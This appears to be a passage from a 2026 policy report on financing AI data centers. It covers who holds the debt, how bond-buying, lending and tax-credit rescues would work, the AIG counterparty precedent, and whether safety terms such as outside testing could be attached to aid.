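*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' new computing would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. The debt would include about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds, and $150 billion from structured finance (securities that pay out from a pool of rents or loans). The bond forecast now looks low, since companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026.

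Each kind of holder comes under pressure in a different way.

| Holder | What it typically holds | What could make it sell or stop lending |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Construction loans, and credit lines to other lenders | Losses that eat into their capital |
| Bond funds | Bonds of hyperscalers and large projects | Investors asking for their money back |
| Life insurers | Long-dated bonds and private loans | Defaults and downgrades |
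| Business development companies | Loans to riskier developers | Banks cutting their credit lines |
| Private credit funds | Whole loans to one borrower | Defaults, since their investors often can't leave quickly |

Banks had also committed $2.6 trillion to other financial firms by the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. About a quarter of that was for private equity, business development companies and private credit. Life insurers have bought more risky and hard-to-sell assets over the past decade, and the largest insurers have high debts by historical standards. Fed governor Lisa Cook warned that such links between financial firms give unexpected losses more ways to spread, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025).

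A project's debt can have more classes than senior and junior. The rating agency KBRA (2026) describes a deal in which the data-center company Flexential offered four classes of notes backed by 28 of its sites. Suppose a smaller project owes its safest class $60 million a year, its middle class $25 million and its riskiest class $15 million. If annual rent after running costs falls from $110 million to $70 million, the safest class still gets its full $60 million, the middle class gets $10 million, and the riskiest class gets nothing.

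The Fed found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies hold some of the riskier debt. Ordinary bond funds tend to buy the safest class. If a government bought only the safest debt, it would protect savers in those funds, but insurers could still lose money on their riskier debt. Holders of the riskier debt would benefit a little if the purchases raised prices across the market.

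### How Meta's Hyperion financing works

Hyperion relies more on a guarantee from Meta than on layers of debt. In October 2025, Meta put the campus's land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture with the Blue Owl funds. The funds paid in about $7 billion, and Meta took out about $3 billion in cash. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of the funds' 80% stake at about $2.5 billion, so borrowed money probably made up most of the $7 billion.

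Beignet borrowed about $27 billion for a project worth about $30 billion. That is 90% of the project's value, compared with the 70% to 80% that Van Nieuwerburgh considers normal for such buildings. If the campus lost a third of its value before Beignet repaid any debt, it would be worth $20 billion and bondholders would be short $7 billion. If Beignet had borrowed 75% instead, they would be short $2.5 billion.

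Lenders accepted such a thin cushion because Meta backed the deal. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee set off a bidding war among them. Meta is the only tenant, with consecutive four-year leases from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. At each renewal, it can give up part or all of the campus. Its residual value guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, so it should cover all four dates on which Meta could leave early.

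S&P treated Meta's guarantee as a reason to rate the bonds highly, The Information reported, but valued it at zero when assessing Meta's own debts, according to IFR. Meta reported that the most it could lose on the venture, including future rent and funding, was $45.95 billion at the end of 2025 (Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*). Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta will pay more than $5 billion in extra interest, through its rent, to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

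Investors have since become warier. The bonds rose as high as 110 cents on the dollar soon after the sale, then fell to 94.4 cents in September 2026, on a day when Meta's shares soared (Wise, 2026, *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*). PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them. By the autumn it had sold about half, mostly while prices were high (杨, *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位*). Officials would need a current list of holders, because the benefit would go to whoever owned the bonds at the time of the rescue.

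OpenAI is even further removed from the lenders at an Oracle campus in Michigan. The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone set up a company called RD Michigan Property Owner I, which issued $14 billion of notes to build the campus. An Oracle subsidiary signed the leases and Oracle guaranteed them, according to KBRA (2026). Oracle is leasing the campus to provide computing for OpenAI, but OpenAI neither issued the notes nor signed the leases. According to 杨, the notes had fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88.

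### Three ways to help, and who signs

A central bank could lend against data-center bonds. For example, a bond fund might pledge bonds with a market value of $100 million and borrow $85 million to pay departing investors. In 2009, the Federal Reserve similarly lent to investors who bought securities backed by car loans, credit card balances and other debts. The investor is the borrower in such a program, so a lab would have no part in it, just as the people who took out the car loans had no part in the 2009 program.

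A central bank could also buy the bonds. The Fed's emergency powers let it lend but not buy corporate debt directly, so in 2020 it lent to a special purpose vehicle that bought the bonds. If it did the same with the Michigan notes, the money would move in five steps:

1. The Treasury approves the program and puts in money to absorb the first losses. The Fed lends the vehicle the rest.
2. The vehicle buys notes with a face value of $1 billion from a bond fund for $880 million.
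3. The fund pays the investors who want to leave.
4. The notes' issuer keeps collecting rent from Oracle, and now sends the interest to the vehicle.
5. OpenAI keeps paying Oracle for computing.

The Treasury, the Fed, the vehicle and the bond fund all sign documents, but Oracle and OpenAI don't, and nobody has to tell them about the sale.

In 2020 the Fed first planned to have each company certify that its bonds qualified. It then created its own index of eligible bonds so it could buy them without asking the companies. That year's relief law limited share buybacks, dividends and executive pay at companies that took certain direct loans under it. A company didn't become subject to those limits when the Fed bought its bonds from investors.

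Governments can also support the institutions that hold the debt. In 2008 the Treasury temporarily guaranteed money market funds after one of them lost money on Lehman's debt. In 2009 it invested $3.4 billion in the insurer Hartford and $950 million in Lincoln National. An insurer that took public capital could promise to hold more reserves or stop buying junior data-center debt, but it couldn't promise that OpenAI would delay a model, because it has no contract with OpenAI that would let it require a delay.

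All these forms of help fail the control test. Enforceable rights don't change that, since the government would be enforcing them against an investor.

### What AIG's counterparties received

AIG is the best-known case of rescue money passing through one firm to others. The banks that had bought its protection could demand collateral as mortgage securities fell in value. By November 5, 2008, seven weeks after its rescue, AIG had drawn about $61 billion of its $85 billion credit line, according to the House Oversight Committee (2012). AIG was still posting collateral, and the New York Fed feared that another downgrade would bankrupt it.

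The New York Fed responded by lending to a vehicle called Maiden Lane III. The vehicle bought the underlying securities from the banks, which canceled their contracts with AIG in return, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The banks received about $27 billion from the vehicle and kept about $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already given them. They therefore got the full $62 billion face value of the securities, although the market price was less than half that. Société Générale got about $16.5 billion of the total and Goldman Sachs about $14 billion.

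The special inspector general for the 2008 rescue program (SIGTARP) criticized this outcome a year later. According to *TARP Watchdog* (O'Hara 2009), it found that the New York Fed had made only "limited efforts to negotiate concessions." Officials had called the eight largest counterparties and asked them to accept less than full payment. UBS offered to take 2% less if the others did the same, but the rest refused. A 2% cut for everyone would have saved about $1.2 billion.

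SIGTARP's *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* concluded that the rescue had in effect transferred tens of billions of dollars from the government to the banks. According to ITIJ's *AIG bailout criticised*, it also found that the original loan, whose interest rate came from the private bankers' draft, didn't meet AIG's long-term need for cash. Neil Barofsky, who led SIGTARP, later told Congress of concerns about whether the government had been fully open (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). AIG didn't publish the banks' names until March 2009, four months after the payments.

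The New York Fed (2010) answered the audit in testimony to the House, arguing that it had almost no bargaining power. It had just saved AIG, so the banks wouldn't have believed a threat to let AIG fail. It had only days before AIG reported a large loss, and its officials thought it wrong to use their authority as bank supervisors to force concessions. French regulators had also said that the French banks couldn't legally accept a loss unless AIG was bankrupt.

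The financial results support the New York Fed more than its critics expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2013) shows that AIG repaid the Fed's loans completely, and that the Fed's support earned the public $35.6 billion. The Treasury's investment lost $12.5 billion, leaving an overall gain of about $23 billion. But a profit doesn't prove that the banks needed full payment. If they had received slightly less, the public would have earned more for the risk it took.

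The defense is most useful as a warning to seek concessions before a rescue. In September 2008 the banks faced heavy losses if AIG failed, but officials asked them for nothing. By November officials needed the banks' signatures to cancel the contracts, and the banks no longer had a reason to concede anything. Officials rescuing data-center lenders would have even less leverage over the labs, because the labs wouldn't need to sign anything at any stage.

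### The case for calming the credit markets

Such a rescue could still be good policy. Officials defended the AIG rescue by arguing that a disorderly failure would have raised borrowing costs and caused further failures, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*. Trouble in AI debt could spread in a similar way. Suppose a bond fund holds $10 billion, including $2 billion of data-center bonds that nobody will buy. If investors ask for $3 billion back, the fund has to sell the bonds of hospitals, carmakers and supermarkets. Prices fall, investors in other funds get nervous, and a supermarket chain with no ties to AI can't refinance its debt.

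Lichtenberg reported that 87% of the 23 market contacts in the Fed's autumn survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. This is evidence of concern, but not of an actual panic.

Protecting pensions and insurance policies is a good reason for a rescue only in some circumstances. An insurer with $100 billion of assets might owe policyholders $92 billion, leaving a cushion of $8 billion. If it held $10 billion of data-center debt and recovered only half, it would lose $5 billion of that cushion. A fall in the debt's market price alone would do much less harm, because an insurer can usually hold the debt until it is repaid. If an insurer does fail, state guaranty funds cover policyholders up to set limits. Officials should therefore ask whether an insurer faces defaults or only lower prices before giving it public money.

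A bond program can work faster than any agreement with labs, and it may not cost much. In 2020 the Fed and Treasury prepared to buy up to $250 billion of existing corporate debt. They bought less than $15 billion, because the promise alone was enough to bring investors back. Officials could hardly negotiate testing, redactions and release dates with OpenAI as quickly as the Fed and Treasury announced that program.

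The price the government pays also matters. If it bought all $14 billion of the Michigan notes at face value instead of the market price of 88 cents on the dollar, it would give their holders almost $1.7 billion extra. Some holders might have bought at 88 cents in the hope of a rescue. Lending against the notes, or buying them near the market price, would meet the need for cash without giving holders that much extra money.

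### What the government gives up

Once a rescue has made lenders safe, a lab has less reason to negotiate with the government. Suppose a lab needs a new $10 billion campus, but investors have stopped buying data-center bonds. The developer building the campus can't borrow, so the lab turns to the government, and officials can ask for outside testing and a say over model releases in return for help. If the Fed has already revived the bond market, the developer can sell bonds to PIMCO or BlackRock, and the lab doesn't need the government's help.

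Officials might try to avoid this by supporting old debt without conditions and attaching safety terms only to new debt. That would calm existing holders, and the terms could go into leases that nobody had signed yet. But in 2020 the Fed also offered to buy new bonds directly from companies, and it closed that program without a single purchase because investors were lending again and companies didn't need it. A lab's landlord would have even less reason to use a program that came with safety terms.

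Members of Congress who would accept a safety law as part of an emergency package may also lose interest in it when markets recover, especially if the Fed acted without needing their votes.

How much influence the government loses depends on which labs were under pressure. Google and Meta can pay for a great deal of construction themselves, and Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, so the government would mainly lose influence over OpenAI and smaller labs with no rich parent company. Leaving supermarkets and carmakers unable to borrow just to keep pressure on those labs would be hard to justify. Officials would do better to have a contract ready and present it to OpenAI in the few days before they announce help for the bond market.

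### Writing a condition that reaches the lab

Officials could instead make the labs' cooperation a condition of helping their landlords' lenders. A program would accept a data-center bond as collateral only if the lab using the building had agreed to safety terms. The rule would need four parts:

- **Covered debt.** Any bond or loan that depends mainly on rent from a data center.
- **Ultimate tenant.** Any company that uses more than, say, 20% of the site's computing to train or run frontier models, however many leases or cloud contracts lie between it and the borrower.
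- **Safety terms.** A signed agreement between that company and CAISI on testing before release, access for evaluators and protection of model weights.
- **Proof.** A certificate from the bond's issuer naming the ultimate tenant, and confirmation from CAISI that the tenant is keeping its agreement.

The second part is essential. Without it, the Michigan notes would qualify if Oracle signed, even though the models belong to OpenAI.

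The checks could work as they did in the Fed's 2009 lending program, where issuers had to certify that their securities qualified and an accounting firm had to examine the claim. Accountants could confirm who uses a data center by looking at its leases and cloud contracts. They couldn't judge a lab's testing, so CAISI would do that and publish a list of labs in good standing. The Fed could then publish the identification numbers of eligible bonds, so that a trader could check one in seconds.

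If a lab broke its agreement, the Fed should keep the bonds it had already accepted, because their holders had done nothing wrong, but it could refuse new debt for that lab's buildings. A lab that has finished building may not care whether its next landlord can borrow, so its agreement with CAISI should also include a fine.

The Fed might doubt that it has the authority to set such terms, because its emergency powers concern credit and don't mention AI models. As a partial precedent, the European Central Bank began favoring companies with better climate records in its corporate bond purchases in October 2022, partly to protect itself from financial risk. American officials could likewise cite financial risk, since a lab whose model causes a disaster may stop paying rent. That argument supports terms on testing and security, but it is weaker for a power to delay releases, because a long delay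 would cut the lab's revenue and make the debt riskier. The Treasury, which has to approve such programs, could ask for the broader terms, but a law would be a safer basis for them.

Even a well-written rule would miss much of the debt. Microsoft's ordinary bonds fund its whole business, so they have no ultimate tenant. Flexential's notes depend on many customers at 28 sites, and perhaps none of those customers trains frontier models. The rule would work best for a large campus with one main user.

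### Why existing leases get in the way

A lab that has already signed a lease doesn't have to accept new terms, even if its landlord's lenders want cash. For the Michigan notes to qualify, OpenAI would have to sign new terms. Oracle might have to change its cloud contract with OpenAI, and the notes' issuer might have to change its leases with Oracle. Noteholders may also have a right to reject changes that make the rent less certain.

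Lenders and bondholders paid for certainty of repayment. Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on both the Hyperion and Michigan deals, says that the credit quality of such bonds follows the tenant's when its lease and guarantees stay in force until the bonds mature. If a new safety term let officials halt a lab's work, the lab might use a halt as an excuse to stop paying rent. The term would therefore have to state that all rent remains due during a halt. The lab would resist such a term harder, because it would be paying for computers it couldn't fully use.

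Noteholders would gain because they could borrow against their notes, while OpenAI would bear the restrictions. The noteholders could share the gain with OpenAI by accepting a lower rent, but that would require an agreement among investors who trade their notes every day.

Hyperion would be simpler, because Meta is the tenant and trains the models itself. Meta might want its bonds to qualify so that it could borrow more cheaply for its next campus. Meta's El Paso project borrowed $12.5 billion in July 2026 at a higher rate than Hyperion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026). Cutting that rate by one percentage point would save $125 million a year. That might persuade Meta to accept outside testing, but it is far too little to buy a veto over its models.

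### How exclusions could spread a panic

A condition works only if officials are willing to refuse some bonds, and refusing them in a panic could be dangerous. Suppose a fund holds two data-center bonds, each with a face value of $1 billion and a price of 90 cents on the dollar. The government announces that it will buy the first at 95 cents and exclude the second because the lab behind it hasn't signed. Investors conclude that nobody will support the second bond, and its price falls to 75 cents. The rescue has then reduced the value of the fund's holdings from $1.8 billion to $1.7 billion.

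Uncertainty could do as much damage as the exclusion. A cloud company may keep its customers' names confidential, so investors might not know for weeks whether a bond qualifies, and they would probably sell before finding out.

Officials would also struggle to keep to their original limits. On March 23, 2020, the Fed limited its bond purchases mainly to investment-grade companies. On April 9 it added some companies that had just lost that rating, along with funds that held junk bonds. A lab with enough debt depending on it could refuse the safety terms and wait for officials to loosen the rules in a similar way. The more its landlords had borrowed, the more likely this would be to work.

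Softer penalties would reduce the danger. The Fed could lend 85 cents per dollar of market value against bonds from labs that had signed and 70 cents against the others, so that no holder was left without cash. Or it could accept all the bonds on equal terms for the first six months and apply the lower amount to non-signers' bonds afterwards. Labs would feel less pressure to sign in either case, particularly in the second if they expected the panic to end within six months.

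The condition would do the least harm if officials announced it well before a crisis and applied it only to leases signed after a certain date. Lenders would then ask for the safety terms themselves, because eligible bonds would be easier to borrow against. But the announcement would also encourage lenders to count on a rescue. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, wants the government to keep pension funds out of speculative data-center debt altogether. If eligibility lowered interest rates by half a percentage point on $500 billion of new debt, borrowers would save $2.5 billion a year before the government had lent anything. Officials could recover some of that by charging a yearly fee for eligibility, similar to the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance.

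## Judging aid that has no single recipient

Even a bond-buying program has a recipient, such as a fund, that signs for the money. But when a government helps the whole AI industry by changing a tax, a rule or its own purchases, many of the companies that gain never have to apply. Officials may therefore never get a chance to bargain with them over safety, so any safety terms usually have to be in the measure itself.

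### Overt and covert bailouts

In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, written after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block (1992) defined a bailout as government help intended to save enterprises in financial distress. An overt bailout is explicit and is usually direct aid, a loan or a guarantee. A covert bailout helps a troubled company less visibly, through a tax break, relief from a costly regulation or protection from foreign competitors.

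To tell whether a measure is meant for one company, officials should check who could use it in practice. In 1983, the Reagan administration raised tariffs on imported motorcycles with engines larger than 700 cubic centimeters. The order didn't mention Harley-Davidson, but Harley-Davidson was the only American company making engines that size. General wording can also disguise a direct bailout. A 1971 law offered loan guarantees to any business that met its conditions, up to a total of $250 million, the exact amount the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted. The program closed two years later without helping any other company.

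Block separates bailouts from "incentive subsidies", which encourage an activity and are often open to companies in any financial condition. A tax credit could be an incentive subsidy in a boom, but the same credit could be a bailout if Congress passed it in a slump to save companies that could no longer pay for their buildings.

Four measures have dominated the argument over whether AI companies are getting covert help.

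| Measure | Who gains directly | Status in early December 2026 | Room for safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% tax credit for data centers | Owners of new data centers | Requested by OpenAI in 2025, and would need a change in the law | Eligibility rules |
| SEC letter on data-center bonds | Companies that sell the bonds | Issued July 29, with no legal force | Almost none |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Builders of power plants, power lines and pipelines | Signed December 3 | Some, but Congress used it for electricity costs |
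| Federal purchases of AI | Labs and cloud companies | Growing | Contract terms |

### A tax credit for data centers

In October 2025, nine days before Friar suggested a federal guarantee, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to data centers. Congress created the credit in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States, and in 2025 raised it from 25% of a project's cost to 35%. OpenAI also wanted grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, according to a letter by Senator Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

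The credit would go to whoever owned the data center and would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion campus. Chip companies that owe no tax can take the existing credit as cash. If Congress kept that rule, a neocloud losing money could benefit as much as Microsoft. A lab that rented the campus would gain only if its landlord lowered the rent.

Congress could limit the credit to data centers whose ultimate tenant, the AI lab, had agreed to let CAISI test its models. A landlord with $3.5 billion at stake would insist on that agreement before signing a lease. Companies already have to repay the chip credit if they expand certain chipmaking in China within ten years of taking it. A similar rule could make the landlord repay the data center credit if the lab stopped cooperating with CAISI. The lease should then make the lab reimburse the landlord, because otherwise the lab could break its promise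 at the landlord's expense.

A tax credit could also reach labs that don't need a rescue. Google would collect $35 billion on $100 billion of new data centers. It might accept outside testing in exchange for that much money, even though it would turn down a loan slightly cheaper than private lenders offer.

But the credit would be an expensive way to get models tested. It would cost $350 billion for every $1 trillion of construction, and much of that would pay for data centers companies would have built anyway. It would also give labs more computing power to train the models that worry officials. The case for safety terms is therefore strongest if Congress has already decided to subsidize data centers for other reasons.

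### Bonds outside the securitization rules

Securitization means selling bonds that investors expect to be repaid from the income that assets produce. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required companies that package loans this way to keep some of the risk, generally 5%, so that they would lose money along with their investors if the loans went bad.

On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins asked staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether those rules covered certain data-center bonds. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) reported that the staff agreed six days later that they didn't. The reasoning was that the rules cover financial assets that turn into cash within a limited time. A mortgage ends when the borrower repays it, but a data center remains after its owner repays the bonds.

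Companies that sell these bonds no longer have to follow the 5% rule as a precaution. They can also skip a rule against conflicts of interest and some disclosures, including one about outside reviews of the assets, though laws against fraud still apply. But Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) notes that sponsors of these deals typically keep 30% or more of the risk, so a 5% minimum hardly affected them. The change would matter more if competition led sponsors to keep much less.

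News reports in August described the letter as an exemption. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count it among the administration's favors to the industry and argue that it will make risky AI debt easier to sell throughout the financial system. They may be right about the effect, but the staff were interpreting a definition that applies to healthy and struggling companies alike.

The letter also gave officials no way to bargain for AI safety measures. The SEC's staff couldn't reasonably have told Latham & Watkins that a data center would count as a financial asset unless the tenant tested its AI models. The SEC could try to require sellers of data-center bonds to name the ultimate tenant. That would help investors, and it would help the Federal Reserve if it ever had to decide which bonds to accept in a rescue, but it wouldn't change how the tenant develops AI.

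### Faster permits for power

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

The law speeds up permits for projects such as power lines, pipelines and solar farms. It also narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits. Little of the text is about data centers, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, argues that the law is still a data-center law because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening new sites.

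Many environmental groups opposed the permitting reform bill. House Democratic leaders also voted against it, objecting that it "eliminates judicial review" and weakens tribal sovereignty, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Renewable energy companies supported it because wind and solar farms need new power lines.

In return, the law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that these data centers will contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The estimate comes from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, which cited a consultancy's report.

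A law that loosens rules can therefore also impose conditions. The conditions here deal with electricity bills, which had been a major issue in the midterm elections. Congress could have tried to require testing at labs that use the new power, but that would have been hard to enforce through permits. The company that gets a permit for a power line may sell electricity to a utility, which supplies a data center, which rents computers to a lab.

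The law would also be a poor rescue. If a neocloud's customer stops paying, a faster permit for a power line won't cover the neocloud's next loan payment. In a slump, new power might even hurt existing operators by helping competitors open more data centers.

### Limits on liability

Relief from lawsuits could affect AI safety more directly. On November 12, 2026, the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The administration presented this as an update to aging rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the limits would protect labs from paying for damage like that caused by the attack on Hugging Face. The limits might encourage companies to disclose attacks sooner, but they would also weaken labs' financial incentive to prevent attacks.

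Block's account of nuclear power suggests what a government could ask for in exchange for aid. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised to cover up to another $500 million, and the law shielded the industry from claims above that. Block calls this a "prospective" bailout because it protected companies before any accident happened. The operators needed a federal license, so they couldn't get the protection without accepting government oversight.

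Congress could likewise require a lab to buy insurance and submit new models for testing in exchange for a limit on its liability. The limit would appeal to Google and Anthropic as well as to a lab short of money. The exchange would make people safer only if the tests prevented more harm than the weaker threat of lawsuits allowed. Without a testing requirement, a limit on liability would probably harm AI safety more than any of the other measures.

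### Whether a bailout has already begun

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that the US government "has already started bailing out the AI industry." Its evidence includes federal investments in AI companies, tax subsidies for data centers, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply Block's term "covert bailout" to the permitting law. The Open Markets Institute is more cautious about timing, since Sherer urges policymakers to resist demands that companies have yet to make.

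The opposing view is that these are ordinary industrial policies. Governments have long subsidized construction, promoted exports and tried to shorten permit reviews, and healthy companies can benefit from all three. Even Warren, in her letter, calls tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for supporting critical industries, though she objects to using them to protect billionaires' investments.

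Block's definition mostly supports this second view. Microsoft has S&P's highest credit rating, so officials can't have meant the Three Mile Island loan to save it from failure. Versions of permitting reform had been stalled in Congress for decades. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point out that the administration's favors accelerated in November, as investors were abandoning AI stocks. The timing is some evidence that the administration wanted to prop up the industry, but senators had introduced the permitting bill in September, and the SEC's letter dates from July.

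OpenAI's request for a tax credit is harder to judge. In her letter, Warren reports that the company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and suggests that it may be deliberately making itself too important to fail. If Congress granted the credit after OpenAI's landlords had run out of money, it would be a covert bailout, even if Google could claim it too.

Critics have a stronger case when they complain that such help is hard to see. A loan to OpenAI would have an amount and a contract that voters could examine, while a tax credit may only reduce what the government collects. *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (Block, 2010) calls for the federal budget to account for bailouts that work through taxes and regulation. Officials could publish an estimate of the data-center credit's cost before Congress voted on it. The value of a faster permit or a limit on lawsuits would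 be much harder to estimate.

### The government as a customer

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the growing public role in financing AI, including government contracts, "a slow-roll cash injection". So far the contracts are small for the largest labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than two days of OpenAI's current revenue. Federal purchases would have to grow many times over to keep a company like OpenAI in business during a slump.

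Purchases have an advantage over the other three measures because the government can deal with the lab itself. An agency could refuse to buy from any lab that didn't give CAISI its new models before release. Trump set a precedent for terms about how a model behaves in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and political neutrality, and to put those standards in their contracts. A safety term would need to cover all of a lab's frontier models, because otherwise the lab could follow it only for the version it sold to the government.

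The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can also use this power to remove safeguards. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defense contractors as well as to the Pentagon.

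The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

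The appeals court's reasoning could complicate safety terms. Officials might want a lab to be able to withdraw a model after finding a dangerous flaw, but the Pentagon could treat that ability as a threat to military operations. A contract would have to specify who could suspend the model, on what grounds and with how much notice.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. In a slump, a lab that got half its revenue from federal contracts would find it much harder to refuse, whether officials wanted more testing or fewer limits on surveillance. If Congress ever approves purchases large enough to keep a lab in business, it should therefore write the main safety terms into the funding law and bar agencies from requiring the lab to drop its safeguards to get the money.

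## Comparing the rescues on one failed data-center lease

If an AI lab failed to pay one data-center lease, a government could rescue the lab, its landlord, a chipmaker or the lenders. Pricing each rescue on the same lease shows how much the government would pay and who would sign an agreement with it. The case below is invented and uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The invented lease

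An operator owns a data-center campus and rents all of it to one frontier lab, which pays its own electricity and running costs. The operator is repaying $30 billion of debt over 15 years at 8% interest. The lab can no longer afford its full rent.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Rent the lab owes | $5 billion |
| Rent the lab can pay | $3 billion |
| Payments on the operator's debt | $3.5 billion |
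| Rent a replacement tenant would pay | $2.5 billion |
| Rent a chipmaker has guaranteed | $3.5 billion |

The guarantee applies only after the lab has left, when the chipmaker pays the difference between the new tenant's rent and $3.5 billion. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio would probably pay out more slowly, because the landlord has to try to rent out the site again at the same price, and then try to sell it, before Nvidia owes the shortfall (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*).

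If the lab leaves and the government does nothing, the replacement tenant pays $2.5 billion a year, the chipmaker adds $1 billion, and the lenders get all their money. The lenders therefore need public help only if the chipmaker can't pay.

### What each rescue costs and who signs

| Rescue | Public cost over three years | Who ends up with the money | Who signs | What the government can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
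| Top up the lab's rent | $6 billion | Operator's shareholders ($4.5 billion) and lenders ($1.5 billion) | The lab | Testing, resident evaluators, a say over releases |
| Cover the operator's debt gap | $1.5 billion | Lenders | The operator | Reports on tenants, approval of the next one |
| Meet the chipmaker's guarantee | $3 billion | Lenders | The chipmaker | Sales records, location checks |
| Buy the debt at face value | About $8.6 billion, lost on a $30 billion purchase | Lenders | The lenders | Repayment, and a claim on the campus after a default |
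| Let a hyperscaler take over the lease | Nothing | No public money | The hyperscaler and the operator | Nothing, apart from any merger review |

Topping up the rent costs $2 billion a year and is the only one of these rescues that the lab signs. It is also wasteful, because the operator could cover its debt payments with only $500 million a year on top of what the lab can pay. The other $1.5 billion a year goes to the operator's shareholders, who would normally be the first to lose money.

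In the cheapest rescue, the government covers only the debt gap. The lab pays $3 billion a year and the government pays the operator $500 million. The lab saves $6 billion in rent over three years, the same as with the top-up, but it signs nothing and so takes on no duties.

The other two public rescues assume that the lab has left. Meeting the chipmaker's guarantee costs $1 billion a year, which over 15 years is about $8.6 billion in today's money at 8% interest. Buying the debt costs $30 billion up front because it settles all 15 years at once. The replacement tenant's rent can support about $21.4 billion of that debt, so the government gives the lenders about $8.6 billion, as much as the guarantee would cost. On the same basis, covering the debt gap would cost about $4.3 billion and topping up the rent about $17.1 billion. Pricing a rescue over three years can therefore understate its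 cost when nobody knows whether the lab will recover by then.

Lenders get everything they are owed in all four public rescues. They would get less only if officials imposed a haircut.

In the private takeover, the hyperscaler pays the full rent, so the lenders and the operator's shareholders also avoid losses. The public neither pays nor gains anything. The lab might stay as the hyperscaler's tenant or lose the campus, but either way officials would have no contract through which to influence its models.

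Officials should also look for money the operator already has. Nvidia's landlord in Ohio must use the tenant's security deposit and any debt-payment reserve before asking Nvidia to cover certain costs. If the operator in this example had set aside six months of debt payments, or $1.75 billion, it could cover its $500 million annual gap for three and a half years, but the reserve would last only six months if the campus were empty.

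A government could also take over the lab. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes this for labs that investors abandon. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and pay would be in line with the civil service. The government would control every release, but it would also owe the full $5 billion rent and the lab's other bills. The pay cuts could also drive away the researchers it needed, and the article accepts that some would leave.

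### How the results change

The table below changes one assumption at a time. It shows the public cost over three years, or the loss on the purchase if the government buys the debt.

| Rescue | Original case | No replacement tenant | Three labs fail together | 20% haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top up the lab's rent | $6 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Cover the debt gap | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
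| Meet the guarantee | $3 billion | $10.5 billion | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Buy the debt | $8.6 billion | Up to $30 billion | $51.4 billion | $2.6 billion |

#### No replacement tenant

Nvidia says that if OpenAI stopped using the Ohio campus, another qualified tenant could take the capacity. That might not be true in a slump. If nobody wanted the hypothetical campus, meeting the guarantee would cost $3.5 billion a year, and the debt would be worth only what the buildings could sell for.

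The rescues that keep the lab in place would cost the same as before, so they would look like better value. Knowing this, the lab might claim it could pay only $2 billion a year. Covering the operator's debt gap would then cost $4.5 billion over three years, still less than half the cost of meeting the guarantee. To find out whether the lab was bluffing, officials would need to see its accounts before agreeing to anything.

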